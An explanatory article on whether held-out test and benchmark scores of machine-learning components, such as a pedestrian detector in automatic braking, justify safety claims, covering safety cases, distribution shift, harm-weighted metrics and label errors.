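# Inferring the safety of machine-learning components from test-set and benchmark results

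## Safety arguments, learned components and held-out tests

Many machines whose failure can injure people now contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A car's pedestrian detector is one example. Its developers collected pictures of streets, marked the people in them, and used a machine-learning algorithm to adjust a neural network until its outputs agreed with the marks. Developers judge a learned component mainly by running it on examples kept out of training and counting its mistakes. A low count often becomes the main reason for claiming that the component will behave safely in use. This inference draws on safety engineering and machine learning, two fields that developed separately and sometimes use the same word for different things.

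### Safety cases, hazards and acceptable risk

Safety engineers write down their reasons for trusting a system in a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its claims are the statements that a sceptical reader should come to accept. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records, and the arguments explain why that evidence supports those claims. For an automatic braking system, a safety case cut down to five lines might read:

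1. Claim: on rural roads in daylight, the braking system poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians or to people in cars.
2. Argument: the system can do harm by failing to brake for a pedestrian or by braking hard for nothing, so the claim holds if both are rare enough.
3. Sub-claim: the pedestrian detector misses few enough of the people in the car's path, and reports few enough who are not there.
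4. Evidence: counts of missed and falsely reported pedestrians on labelled images that the developers kept out of training.
5. Assumption: the radar, camera and brakes work as specified, and drivers rely on the system only on such roads.

Real safety arguments are much longer. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. It follows AMLAS, a University of York method for building such cases, which required 34 items of evidence and documentation even though the simulated road had at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

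Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already call for safety cases. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems and built them around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules don't cover simpler driver aids such as lane keeping, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

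A hazard is generally a potential source of harm, but ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, includes only harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examine this narrower definition in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. It fits learned components badly, because a detector that overlooks a woman in a dark coat may have no broken part or programming error. It may be working as built and still not be good enough. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards.

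Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK, missing a pedestrian and what they call ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe because the pedestrian may well die. Ghost braking can also kill, and it is worse in one respect, because nobody in the car can counteract a sudden full stop on an open road, whereas a driver who sees a pedestrian that SMIRK missed can still brake.

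Nobody can bring such risks to zero, so a safety case must specify how much risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". The UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Developers can't test against either standard until it is expressed in numbers. Paterson and colleagues sketch how to do this for a stop-sign detector. Engineers first decide, perhaps from the record of careful drivers, how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they would tolerate. They then estimate how many signs a car meets in that distance, and divide the first number by the second. If they tolerate one miss per 1,000 miles and expect 500 signs (figures invented here), the car may miss one sign in 500. The camera captures each sign in many successive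 frames, so the required detection rate per frame can be lower. In their example, the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it.

### Why test results carry so much weight

Engineers following ISO 26262 argue that ordinary software is safe mainly from how it was developed, and make little use of error rates. They start from the hazards, set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals step by step into software requirements. They check each new document against the one before it, so that a reader can trace any piece of code back to the hazard it guards against. Reviewers inspect the code, and testers derive their cases from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests have run. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 such methods in the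 software part of the standard, which recommends them more or less strongly depending on the risk. The paper explains the rationale as being that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

Some of SMIRK's code can be checked this way. Its radar logic computes the time until the car would hit an object ahead and activates the pedestrian detector if that time is under four seconds. A reviewer can quickly compare that rule with the requirement, and a few tests will cover both branches.

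No such check is possible for the detector itself. Salay and Czarnecki take up a question that earlier researchers had raised: "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People learn the category largely from examples, and rules capture only part of it. A rule that pedestrians must be less than nine feet tall helps to reject absurd detections, but it doesn't determine which of the many things under nine feet are pedestrians. Reading the program does not help either, because the behaviour is encoded in a large number of numerical weights. Structural coverage becomes almost meaningless because the network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so one photograph can exercise nearly all of the code. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning in cars, therefore concludes that some of the standard's process requirements cannot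 apply to learned units.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what fraction of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would remain usable for machine-learning components, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half would remain usable (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). With a specification but a model that people cannot interpret, the fraction is 0.97 for testing but only 0.26 for verification. Each figure accounts for only one of these two obstacles, but a neural network that recognises pedestrians presents both.

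*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) comes close to treating the training data as the specification, though it warns that such a specification will always be incomplete. Salay and Czarnecki reject this view because a proper specification covers every possible input, perhaps infinitely many, whereas a training set covers only the inputs that somebody collected. A model that agrees with the data it was fitted to has also passed no independent check. The earlier paper by Salay and colleagues offers a compromise in which engineers can still state the top requirement ("identify pedestrians"), trace it to a hazard, and write careful requirements for the data. Borg and colleagues did this, requiring images that showed pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle at which the camera could capture an upright person, and at every pace up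 to a run of 15 km/h.

That improves the data but does not show how often the finished detector is wrong. Mathematical proof is the alternative, but existing techniques cover only narrow classes of change to an image and do not scale to large networks, so verification, in the National Academies' words, "is forced to rely on testing". Safety arguments for conventional software used testing as one of many kinds of evidence, but those for a learned component depend mostly on testing, which has to support a claim about the component's error rate.

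### Training, validation and test sets

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, developers begin with pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$, where each $x_i$ is an input such as an image and each $y_i$ is the correct answer, usually supplied by a person. They assume that some unknown function $f$ links the two, and the training algorithm searches for a function $h$ that approximates it. A low error on the training pairs is little evidence that $h$ will be accurate on new inputs, because the algorithm chose $h$ for its low error on those pairs. $h$ may have overfitted, meaning that it fits accidental details of the training data that will not recur elsewhere.

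Developers therefore divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model on the training set, then compare versions and adjust settings on the validation set. Because they keep whichever version does best on the validation set, that score is also too optimistic. The held-out test set consists of labelled examples not used for fitting or tuning, and developers use it to estimate how often the component errs on new inputs. These terms can confuse teams that include both machine-learning and software engineers. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, warn that "validation" in machine learning means this routine tuning by the developers, whereas software engineers use the word for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. AMLAS calls the final, independent set verification data and has an internal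 test set between it and the development data.

In SMIRK, for example, Borg and colleagues put each of the simulator's eight human figures into only one set. The detector trained on a casually dressed man, a man in business dress and a woman in business casual. The final verification set contained a woman in business dress, a male construction worker and a child, so the detector had to recognise a child without having trained on one.

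Suppose now that a team has built a pedestrian detector for an automatic braking system, and that its held-out images contain 40,000 labelled pedestrians. The detector finds 39,800 of them. (The case is invented, though the figures are of a kind that developers report.) Each pedestrian found is a true positive, and each of the 200 missed is a false negative. Recall is the share of real cases that a component detects:

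$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}} = \frac{39{,}800}{40{,}000} = 99.5\%.$$

The remaining 0.5%, or one pedestrian in 200, is the miss rate, the error rate for this one kind of mistake. It looks excellent by the standard of SMIRK, where Borg and colleagues allowed their detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

Recall does not count false positives, which are reports of a pedestrian where there is none. These errors cause ghost braking, yet a detector that reported pedestrians everywhere would have a recall of 100%. Most detectors attach a confidence to each report, and developers choose the threshold above which the system acts. With a lower threshold, the system detects more real pedestrians but also produces more false positives. The usual false-positive rate, which divides false positives by all the cases where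 there is no pedestrian, has no clear meaning for object detection, because nobody can count the places in an image where a pedestrian is absent. Borg and colleagues instead counted false positives per image and set the limit at 0.1%, or one per thousand images, for objects that the radar had already identified as being on a collision course.

A benchmark is a public, fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. RobustBench, for instance, ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand deliberately manipulated pictures. According to a 2025 National Academies report, the best had not scored much above 70%. Benchmarks resemble held-out test sets in form, and people often cite the two together. But a team assembles its own test set for a particular product, whereas many teams use the same benchmark for years, and it isn't designed for any particular vehicle,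 road or hospital.

### Conditions of use, and the distributions P and Q

The first line of the braking example limited its claim to rural roads in daylight. Engineers call such limits the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as places, weather, speeds and users. SMIRK's domain is deliberately very narrow, covering only single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h.

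An operational design domain marks which situations can occur, but it leaves open how often each one does. Two cars may both keep to rural roads in daylight while one passes a school every morning and the other hardly meets anyone on foot. To speak about frequencies one needs probability distributions. Let $P$, the test distribution, be the distribution from which the test examples came, and let $Q$, the operating distribution, describe what the component meets in use. Reliability engineers know $Q$ as the operational profile. The same detector $h$ then has two error rates:

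$$R_P = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[h(x) \neq y], \qquad R_Q = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[h(x) \neq y].$$

SMIRK again shows the difference clearly, because Borg and colleagues wrote $P$ down. For every human figure they ran 616 scenarios, 560 with the person crossing the road and 56 with the person walking along it. The verification set has three figures, so a third of its pedestrian scenarios show a child and another third show a construction worker. Borg and colleagues chose the values to cover the domain systematically, so these proportions don't come from traffic counts. They worked from the simulator's catalogue of objects, whereas a developer of real cars might have used traffic observations and accident statistics. On a real country road without a pavement, people walking along the edge may well outnumber people crossing.

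A gap of this kind may be deliberate. Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent the cases likely to cause trouble, which is a sensible way to find faults. But the overall score then no longer estimates how often the component will make errors on the road.

For the detector with 39,800 hits, 200/40,000 is an estimate of the miss rate under $P$, but the third line of the safety case is about the miss rate under $Q$. Even if $P$ and $Q$ were identical, a given car would meet only a finite number of pedestrians, so the share it missed could differ from the long-run rate, as Salay and colleagues noted in 2017. To conclude from the 99.5% that the braking system is acceptably safe, an engineer also needs premises about the data and about how misses lead to injuries. Reports of test results usually leave these premises unstated.

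## The argument from a test score to safe operation, premise by premise

As it usually appears, the argument about the pedestrian detector has two lines:

1. The detector found 99.5% of the pedestrians in the held-out images.
2. Therefore it is safe in use.

The first line is about pictures that somebody has already taken, and the second is about people whom cars have yet to meet. Part of what is missing is a threshold, which the safety case has to supply from its account of acceptable risk. Suppose that it tolerates a miss rate of 1%, twice the rate in the test. The detector then passes with room to spare, provided that six further premises hold:

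1. The score measures harm: a miss in use is, on average, as harmful as the engineers assumed when they set the threshold.
2. The test is large enough that luck accounts for little of the score.
3. The test distribution $P$ matches the operating distribution $Q$.
4. $Q$ stays as it was at the time of the test.
5. The test data are independent of the training data, and of the choices that developers made while building the detector.
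6. The test covers the rare situations in which the detector is likely to fail and a failure is likely to kill.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general pattern as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the scores $M(F)$ of a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, imply an inference $I$. Three assumptions are standard in machine learning: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. These support an estimate of the model's average error on further data from the same source, which for the detector means its miss rate under $P$. Deciding to use the model requires further assumptions, including that the decision rule reflects what people stand to gain or lose.

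Researchers who compare learning algorithms mostly don't need the other premises, which may be why reports leave them out. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, distinguish evaluations of an algorithm from evaluations of an application, which try to predict what will happen once a model is in use among people and other machines. They read 200 papers from leading conferences on language, vision and medical imaging. The 195 that evaluated a model typically gave single figures without error bars, and many of the popular metrics treat false positives and false negatives alike. The difference between the two errors may not matter much when comparing algorithms, but it matters a great deal in emergency braking. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, note that developers split one collection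 of data into training and test sets, so the two sets resemble each other, but nobody knows how closely either resembles the data in operation.

### Splitting the difference between test error and harm

Let $\hat R$ be the measured miss rate, 0.005 for the detector, and let $R_P$ and $R_Q$ be its true miss rates under $P$ and $Q$. Comparing these with harm requires a common unit. One choice is the ordinary miss, with the consequences that the engineers assumed when they set the threshold. Every miss then gets a weight $w(x,y)$, which is 0 if the miss is harmless, 1 if it is ordinary, and larger if it is worse. The expected harm per pedestrian in use is

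$$H_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\,w(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]$ equals 1 when the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The difference between this harm and the test result splits into three gaps:

$$H_Q - \hat R = \underbrace{(H_Q - R_Q)}_{\text{harm gap}} + \underbrace{(R_Q - R_P)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(R_P - \hat R)}_{\text{estimation gap}}.$$

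The equation always holds, because $R_Q$ and $R_P$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and so cancel. People can disagree only about the size of the gaps. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $R_P$ is 0.006, that $R_Q$ is 0.02, and that the average miss in use is one and a half times as harmful as an ordinary one. Then $H_Q$ is 0.03, and the gaps are 0.010, 0.014 and 0.001. The detector does six times the harm that its score suggests and three times what the safety case allows, even though the test estimated $R_P$ quite well.

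The harm gap equals $R_Q(\bar w - 1)$, where $\bar w$ is the average weight of the misses in use, so it is zero if the score measures harm in the sense of the first premise. It can also be negative. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics count this the same as a miss directly in front of the bumper, which makes the detector look more dangerous than it is.

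If $P$ matches $Q$ at release, the distribution gap is zero and stays zero as long as $Q$ does not change. The estimation gap comes from chance and from dependence between the test and training data. A larger test set reduces the effect of chance, but it does not reduce the effect of dependence in the same way, because a detector that had memorised the test images would score well however many there were. Closing the estimation gap therefore requires a large test set that is independent of the training data.

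Rare dangerous situations are not a separate gap, but they can produce a large harm gap that the test does not reveal. Suppose that one pedestrian in 100,000, under both $P$ and $Q$, is in a situation where the detector always fails, and that each such failure counts as much harm as 1,000 ordinary misses. These cases add 0.00001 to either miss rate but 0.01 to the harm, which uses up the entire tolerance. The chance that a test with 40,000 pedestrians contains none of them is $(1-0.00001)^{40{,}000}$, or about two in three.

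Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used a similar decomposition to compare original test sets with new ones. They rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks using the original procedures, and every model did worse on the new images. They split the drop into adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the old and new distributions, and sampling error, and attributed most of it to the difference in distributions. A safety argument has to support a conclusion about operation on the road rather than performance on a second test set, so it also needs a term for harm.

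The sizes of the gaps depend partly on the order of the steps. If an engineer went from error to harm under $P$ first and changed the distribution afterwards, the total would be the same but might be divided differently. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, face this problem in a medical example and treat their figures as a rough guide to which assumptions matter most. In the trial they reanalyse, language models named the right condition in 95% of cases when doctors had written complete descriptions, 83% when patients wrote the descriptions, and 64% when the information came out over several turns of conversation. When real users consulted a model and then decided for themselves, accuracy was 34%, no better than for people without a model. The fall from 95% to 64% is like a distribution gap, and a more realistic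 test could expose it. The further fall to 34% depends on what people did with the answers, which test questions alone cannot measure.

### In what sense the inference is a fallacy

The two-line argument is deductively invalid, because its first line can be true while its second is false. For example, a detector can score 99.5% on pictures taken at noon and still fail at dusk. The same objection applies to nearly every safety argument because, as Hawkins (2025) explains in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, such arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that their evidence makes the conclusion probable without proving it.

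A more serious charge is that the induction is weak. Logic textbooks speak of hasty generalisation when the evidence is unrepresentative or insufficient, as the chapter *Fallacies of Presumption* puts it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest a way to judge how weak a given step is. They ask whether the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation, and cite a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim. If $a$ is the probability of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and $b$ the probability of seeing it when the claim is false, the measure is

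$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

Here the evidence is the score of 99.5%, and the claim is that the detector is safe in use. Suppose a safe detector would reach this score with probability 0.9. If the test resembles the road, an unsafe detector would reach it with probability of perhaps 0.05, and the measure is 0.89. If unsafe detectors fail mainly in conditions that the test leaves out, they might reach it with probability 0.8, and the measure drops to 0.06. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against attaching numbers to these probabilities and prefer rough grades such as low and high. The example still shows that nobody can grade the two-line argument as it stands, because the same score can be strong evidence or almost worthless depending on facts missing from the argument.

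The inference therefore seems best read as having an unstated warrant. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument underlies the notations for safety cases. In his model, a warrant connects data to a claim and needs its own backing, while rebuttals are the circumstances in which the claim might fail. Here the test score is the data, and the six premises together form the warrant. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to add such premises as explicit side claims until the conclusion follows deductively. Where that is not yet possible, they want engineers to insert a side claim reading "something missing here" so that the gap stays visible.

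Any argument can be made valid by adding enough premises, so validity alone does not make the longer argument a good one. Its advantage is that each premise can now be checked separately. It is a mistake to treat the score as evidence for the added premises, because a result of 99.5% contains no information about, for example, what the roads will look like in five years.

### Fallacies and gaps in practice

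Errors of this kind occur in real safety cases. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that readers without expert knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked the reasoning they thought faulty, then agreed on a common list.

The two readers found 29 fallacies in nine pages of diagrams from a European plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. In most of these, the evidence did not bear on the claim. For instance, one claim was that there was enough evidence for the validity of flight-crew training, but three of its four premises were only statements that someone had specified parts of the training. In two pages of a preliminary argument for the safety of the whole European airspace, the readers found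 14 fallacies. Both objected that the argument inferred a safe airspace from safe regions without considering what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. They found only two fallacies in a Swiss safety case for storing radioactive waste in clay for ten million years.

These counts are rough. On the plan to let aircraft fly closer together, one reader marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, but they agreed on only four. The paper's conclusion that fallacies are prevalent is also based on only three hand-picked cases, and both aviation documents were early versions.

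Greenwell and colleagues then combined their findings with five general lists of fallacies. They dropped emotional appeals, deliberate deception and formal fallacies, and sorted the remaining 33 into eight groups. They left out hasty generalisation, although one reader had marked four instances of it, because its definition would have covered most of the other entries. The argument from a test score therefore has no single place in the taxonomy, and the nearest entry depends on which premise is missing. For example, "arguing from ignorance" means citing a lack of evidence against a claim without having looked for any. A developer does this by concluding that a detector handles rare situations when the test included none. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) remark in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* that passing a test suite shows only the absence of bugs that the suite can find.

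Learned components played no part in that study, but Willers and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, arrived at a similar list from the other direction. Five of their nine safety concerns about deep learning correspond closely to the six premises:

| Premise | Gap that opens without it | Nearest fallacy in Greenwell and colleagues | Nearest concern in Willers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score measures harm | Harm | Fallacious composition | Metrics that neglect safety |
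| The test is large enough | Estimation | Insufficient sample size | None |
| $P$ matches $Q$ | Distribution | Unrepresentative sample | Data unlike the real world |
| $Q$ stays put | Distribution, after release | Unrepresentative sample | Shift over time |
| Test data are independent | Estimation | Omission of key evidence | Poor separation of test and training data |
| Rare dangers are covered | Mostly harm | Arguing from ignorance | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations |

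The Bosch list also includes the quality of the labels, which the six premises assume is good. If the labelers overlooked a pedestrian and the model also misses that pedestrian, the test cannot count the miss.

Later work examines how much doubt remains after engineers have collected their evidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) adapts a four-level scale of uncertainty. Confidence intervals belong to the second level, and doubts about whether the evidence is complete and valid belong to the third. The fourth level is ignorance of how the system and its surroundings work, which cannot be reliably quantified. A larger test set narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the doubts at the higher levels. The article also reports that industry had not agreed on which methods are sufficient to evaluate safety-critical learned functions. In *Effective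 and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps to close before the assurance of AI-based autonomous systems matches that of conventional ones. They trace these gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance arguments, and expect that a combination of extensions to existing methods "may go some way" towards reducing them.

### In defence of test evidence

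Engineers who rely on test scores can fairly reply to much of this that little else shows how often a detector is wrong. Raman and colleagues, despite their criticism, call benchmarks necessary. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, grants that minimising average error addresses the part of safety that concerns known probabilities. He considers this sufficient for a website that chooses news stories and learns from billions of clicks, but not for medical diagnosis, where mistakes do more harm and the data may not represent the patients.

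A safety case also doesn't need certainty. The six premises are stronger than the conclusion requires, because the detector stays within its tolerance of 0.01 if the three gaps add up to no more than 0.005. $P$ may differ from $Q$ in many ways that hardly affect the miss rate, and a deliberately difficult test set can make the distribution gap negative. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise present their conditions as sufficient rather than necessary. For instance, developers may reuse a test set to some extent if they accept wider error bounds or collect more data.

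This defence is right about what the argument needs, but half a percentage point is a small margin. Recht and colleagues rebuilt two benchmarks and found that models lost 11 to 14 points on a careful copy of ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on a copy of the other. Rankings change far less than scores in such tests, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet can track research progress even though its absolute scores do not carry over. Rankings can help a developer choose between two detectors, but the better one may still miss more than 1% of pedestrians.

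Bloomfield and Rushby ask for indefeasibility instead of certainty. This means that engineers must have looked thoroughly for reasons to doubt the case, examined any doubt that remains, and consciously decided what to do about it. For example, if a team records that its images contain no snow and makes the braking system hand over to the driver when snow falls, it has dealt with one such doubt, provided the system recognises snow reliably.

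## What a test score measures and what causes harm

A score of 99.5% counts all of the detector's 200 misses equally, although some would do far more harm than others. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than reading it as 70 mph, though each counts as one error.

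Harm also depends on the rest of the system. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) counts a model's error as a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it well enough. For example, if SMIRK's detector mistakes a shadow for a person, the car won't brake unless the radar has also reported an object on a collision course.

### The same miss rate with different hazards

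Suppose that the held-out test counted each pedestrian once per image. A car approaching someone takes many images, and SMIRK processes ten a second. Suppose also that the braking system acts too late only if the detector misses the same person in five successive images. That takes half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about ten metres. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of five in a row is

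$$0.005^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12},$$

or about three in a trillion. Now suppose that the detector always misses people pushing bicycles, who make up one pedestrian in 200, and never misses anyone else. Its miss rate is still 0.5%, but it never sees one pedestrian in 200, however many images the camera takes.

Misses in successive images are unlikely to be independent, because the images show the same person in the same coat and the same light. If a miss in one image makes a miss in the next 90% likely, the probability of five in a row is $0.005 \times 0.9^4$, or about 1 in 300. This is close to the 1 in 200 expected if misses always occurred together, and far from the 1 in 320 billion expected if they were independent.

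Long runs of misses do occur. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, describe a recorded drive in which a detector called BEVFusion failed to locate a vehicle almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames. BEVFusion's recall for cars on that dataset was only 56%, but even at that rate independent misses would practically never continue for so long. (A detection more than two metres out of place also counted as a miss, so the detector may have seen something.)

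A limit on the average miss rate therefore needs to be combined with limits on how the misses are distributed. Burton suggests a maximum number of successive errors, or equal error rates across different kinds of input. Borg and colleagues set a limit of the first kind for SMIRK, which may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image in 99% of five-image sequences. This is stricter than their 7% limit on misses within 50 metres. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians independently would fail the sequence limit, because about 4% of its sequences would contain two or more misses. Yet the detector that never sees people pushing bicycles would pass, because it fails in only 0.5% of sequences. Engineers have to calculate a separate miss rate for each kind of pedestrian to find this fault, and to check that SMIRK meets Borg and colleagues' requirement to work whatever a pedestrian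 looks like.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Researchers have proposed many task-aware measures, which give more weight to errors that matter more for driving. The safety score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) depends on an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and on the damage a collision could cause.

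Kaul and colleagues measure the effort that a car would need to avoid a collision. If the car approaches an object at relative speed $\Delta v$ from a distance $R$, and takes time $t$ to react, the constant braking it needs is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)}.$$

This version assumes that the object keeps a constant speed. With the study's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary pedestrian 40 metres away needs to brake at 3.2 m/s², which is firm but manageable. From 15 metres away it needs 10.7 m/s², more than the 10 m/s² that the study takes as the physical limit. Failing to detect the pedestrian lowers recall by the same amount in both cases.

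The study scores a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required at any point while the detector was missing it. It scores a false detection by how much speed the car would lose braking for it, so one that persists scores worse than one that appears only briefly. Kaul and colleagues applied these measures to three detection systems on two public datasets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error.

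The weighting also reversed the ranking of two systems on nuScenes. CenterPoint produced 40,172 phantom cars and AB3DMOT produced 36,239, but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and braking for them would have caused about 50% more total speed loss.

The calculation of these weights ignored lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify safety.

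Another approach feeds the detections to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, and measures how much detection errors change the plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) is an early example. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that the scores depend on the planner and are therefore comparable only if they come from the same one.

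Comparing scores with collisions in simulation can help show whether all this improves on ordinary scores. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same simulated car, drove each along 36 routes, and compared their scores with the number of collisions. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison from their own earlier simulations. The table shows each measure's correlation with collisions, where 1 would be perfect. Average precision, the standard measure, combines recall with the share of reports that are correct. The nuScenes score adds errors in properties such as position, size and speed.

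| Measure | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes score | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | 0.96 | not tested |
| nuScenes score, with a penalty for placing objects too far away | not tested | 0.93 |
| Change in planned path, average | 0.77 | not tested |
| Change in planned path, end point | 0.65 | not tested |

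This supports the use of ordinary scores, since detectors that scored better led to fewer crashes. The planner-based measures, which seem most closely related to harm, were the worst predictors of crashes. But half of Schreier and colleagues' detectors had received only half the training, which probably spread their quality widely and made a high correlation more likely. All 16 also used the same planner. And a correlation only helps to rank detectors, whereas a safety case requires an estimate of how many collisions a score of 99.5% implies.

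Of two similar models, the one with the higher ordinary score can be the less safe one. Liao and colleagues retrained a driving model so that errors on the side of an object nearest the car counted for more. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its nuScenes score also fell, from 52.43 to 51.46.

### Wrong labels in the test set

All these detection scores depend on labels, which people sometimes get wrong. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled images from four widely used collections, with at least 11 people judging what each object was, and counted the objects that the original labels had missed. Under their stricter criteria, which excluded small and doubtful objects, the omissions came to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI (street scenes) and 7.3% in COCO (everyday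 photographs). Both figures are several times larger than a miss rate of 0.5%.

If the labelers of the invented test set overlooked pedestrians at the KITTI rate, the images contain 960 more people than the 40,000 on record. If the detector found all 960, its true miss rate is 200/40,960, or 0.49%, and the test wrongly recorded 960 false positives. If it missed them all, the rate is 1,160/40,960, or 2.8%. The detector exceeds its tolerance of 1% once it misses about 210 of the 960. That seems quite possible, because the objects that labelers overlook are mostly small, partly hidden or crowded together, which also makes them hard to detect automatically.

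Label errors can also make a detector look worse than it is. If someone has labelled a post as a person, a detector that correctly ignores the post is scored as having missed a person. Just 200 such labels would account for the detector's entire miss rate.

Changing a test set's labels can greatly alter a detector's score. With new labels on KITTI, the average precision of YOLOv8-L, a detector tuned on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. These changes partly reflect a different task, because KITTI's makers had deliberately excluded some areas of the images from scoring. Rankings changed much less on the other three datasets, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that label quality mainly affects absolute scores.

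Expert labels have the same problem. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three retinal specialists first labelled images by majority vote and then settled their disagreements by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors when measured against the adjudicated labels than against the majority-vote labels.

Before engineers can correct a score for label errors, someone has to recheck the labels, and software can do only part of that work. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) reports a rate of 18% for missing and inaccurate pedestrian labels in KITTI, and that the best automatic methods overlooked up to 66% of the label errors.

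### Failure logs that leave out the type of error

Once a system is in use, its operating record can supplement the test results. Such records often show that a component failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study how this omission affects claims about a safety monitor, which either allows an autonomous vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes.

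They use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence in a claim that fits both the assessor's prior beliefs and the record. The claim here concerns the total failure rate, with false alarms and misses added together. The type of each failure still makes a difference to such a claim, and a deliberately pessimistic method does not allow for that detail when it is missing.

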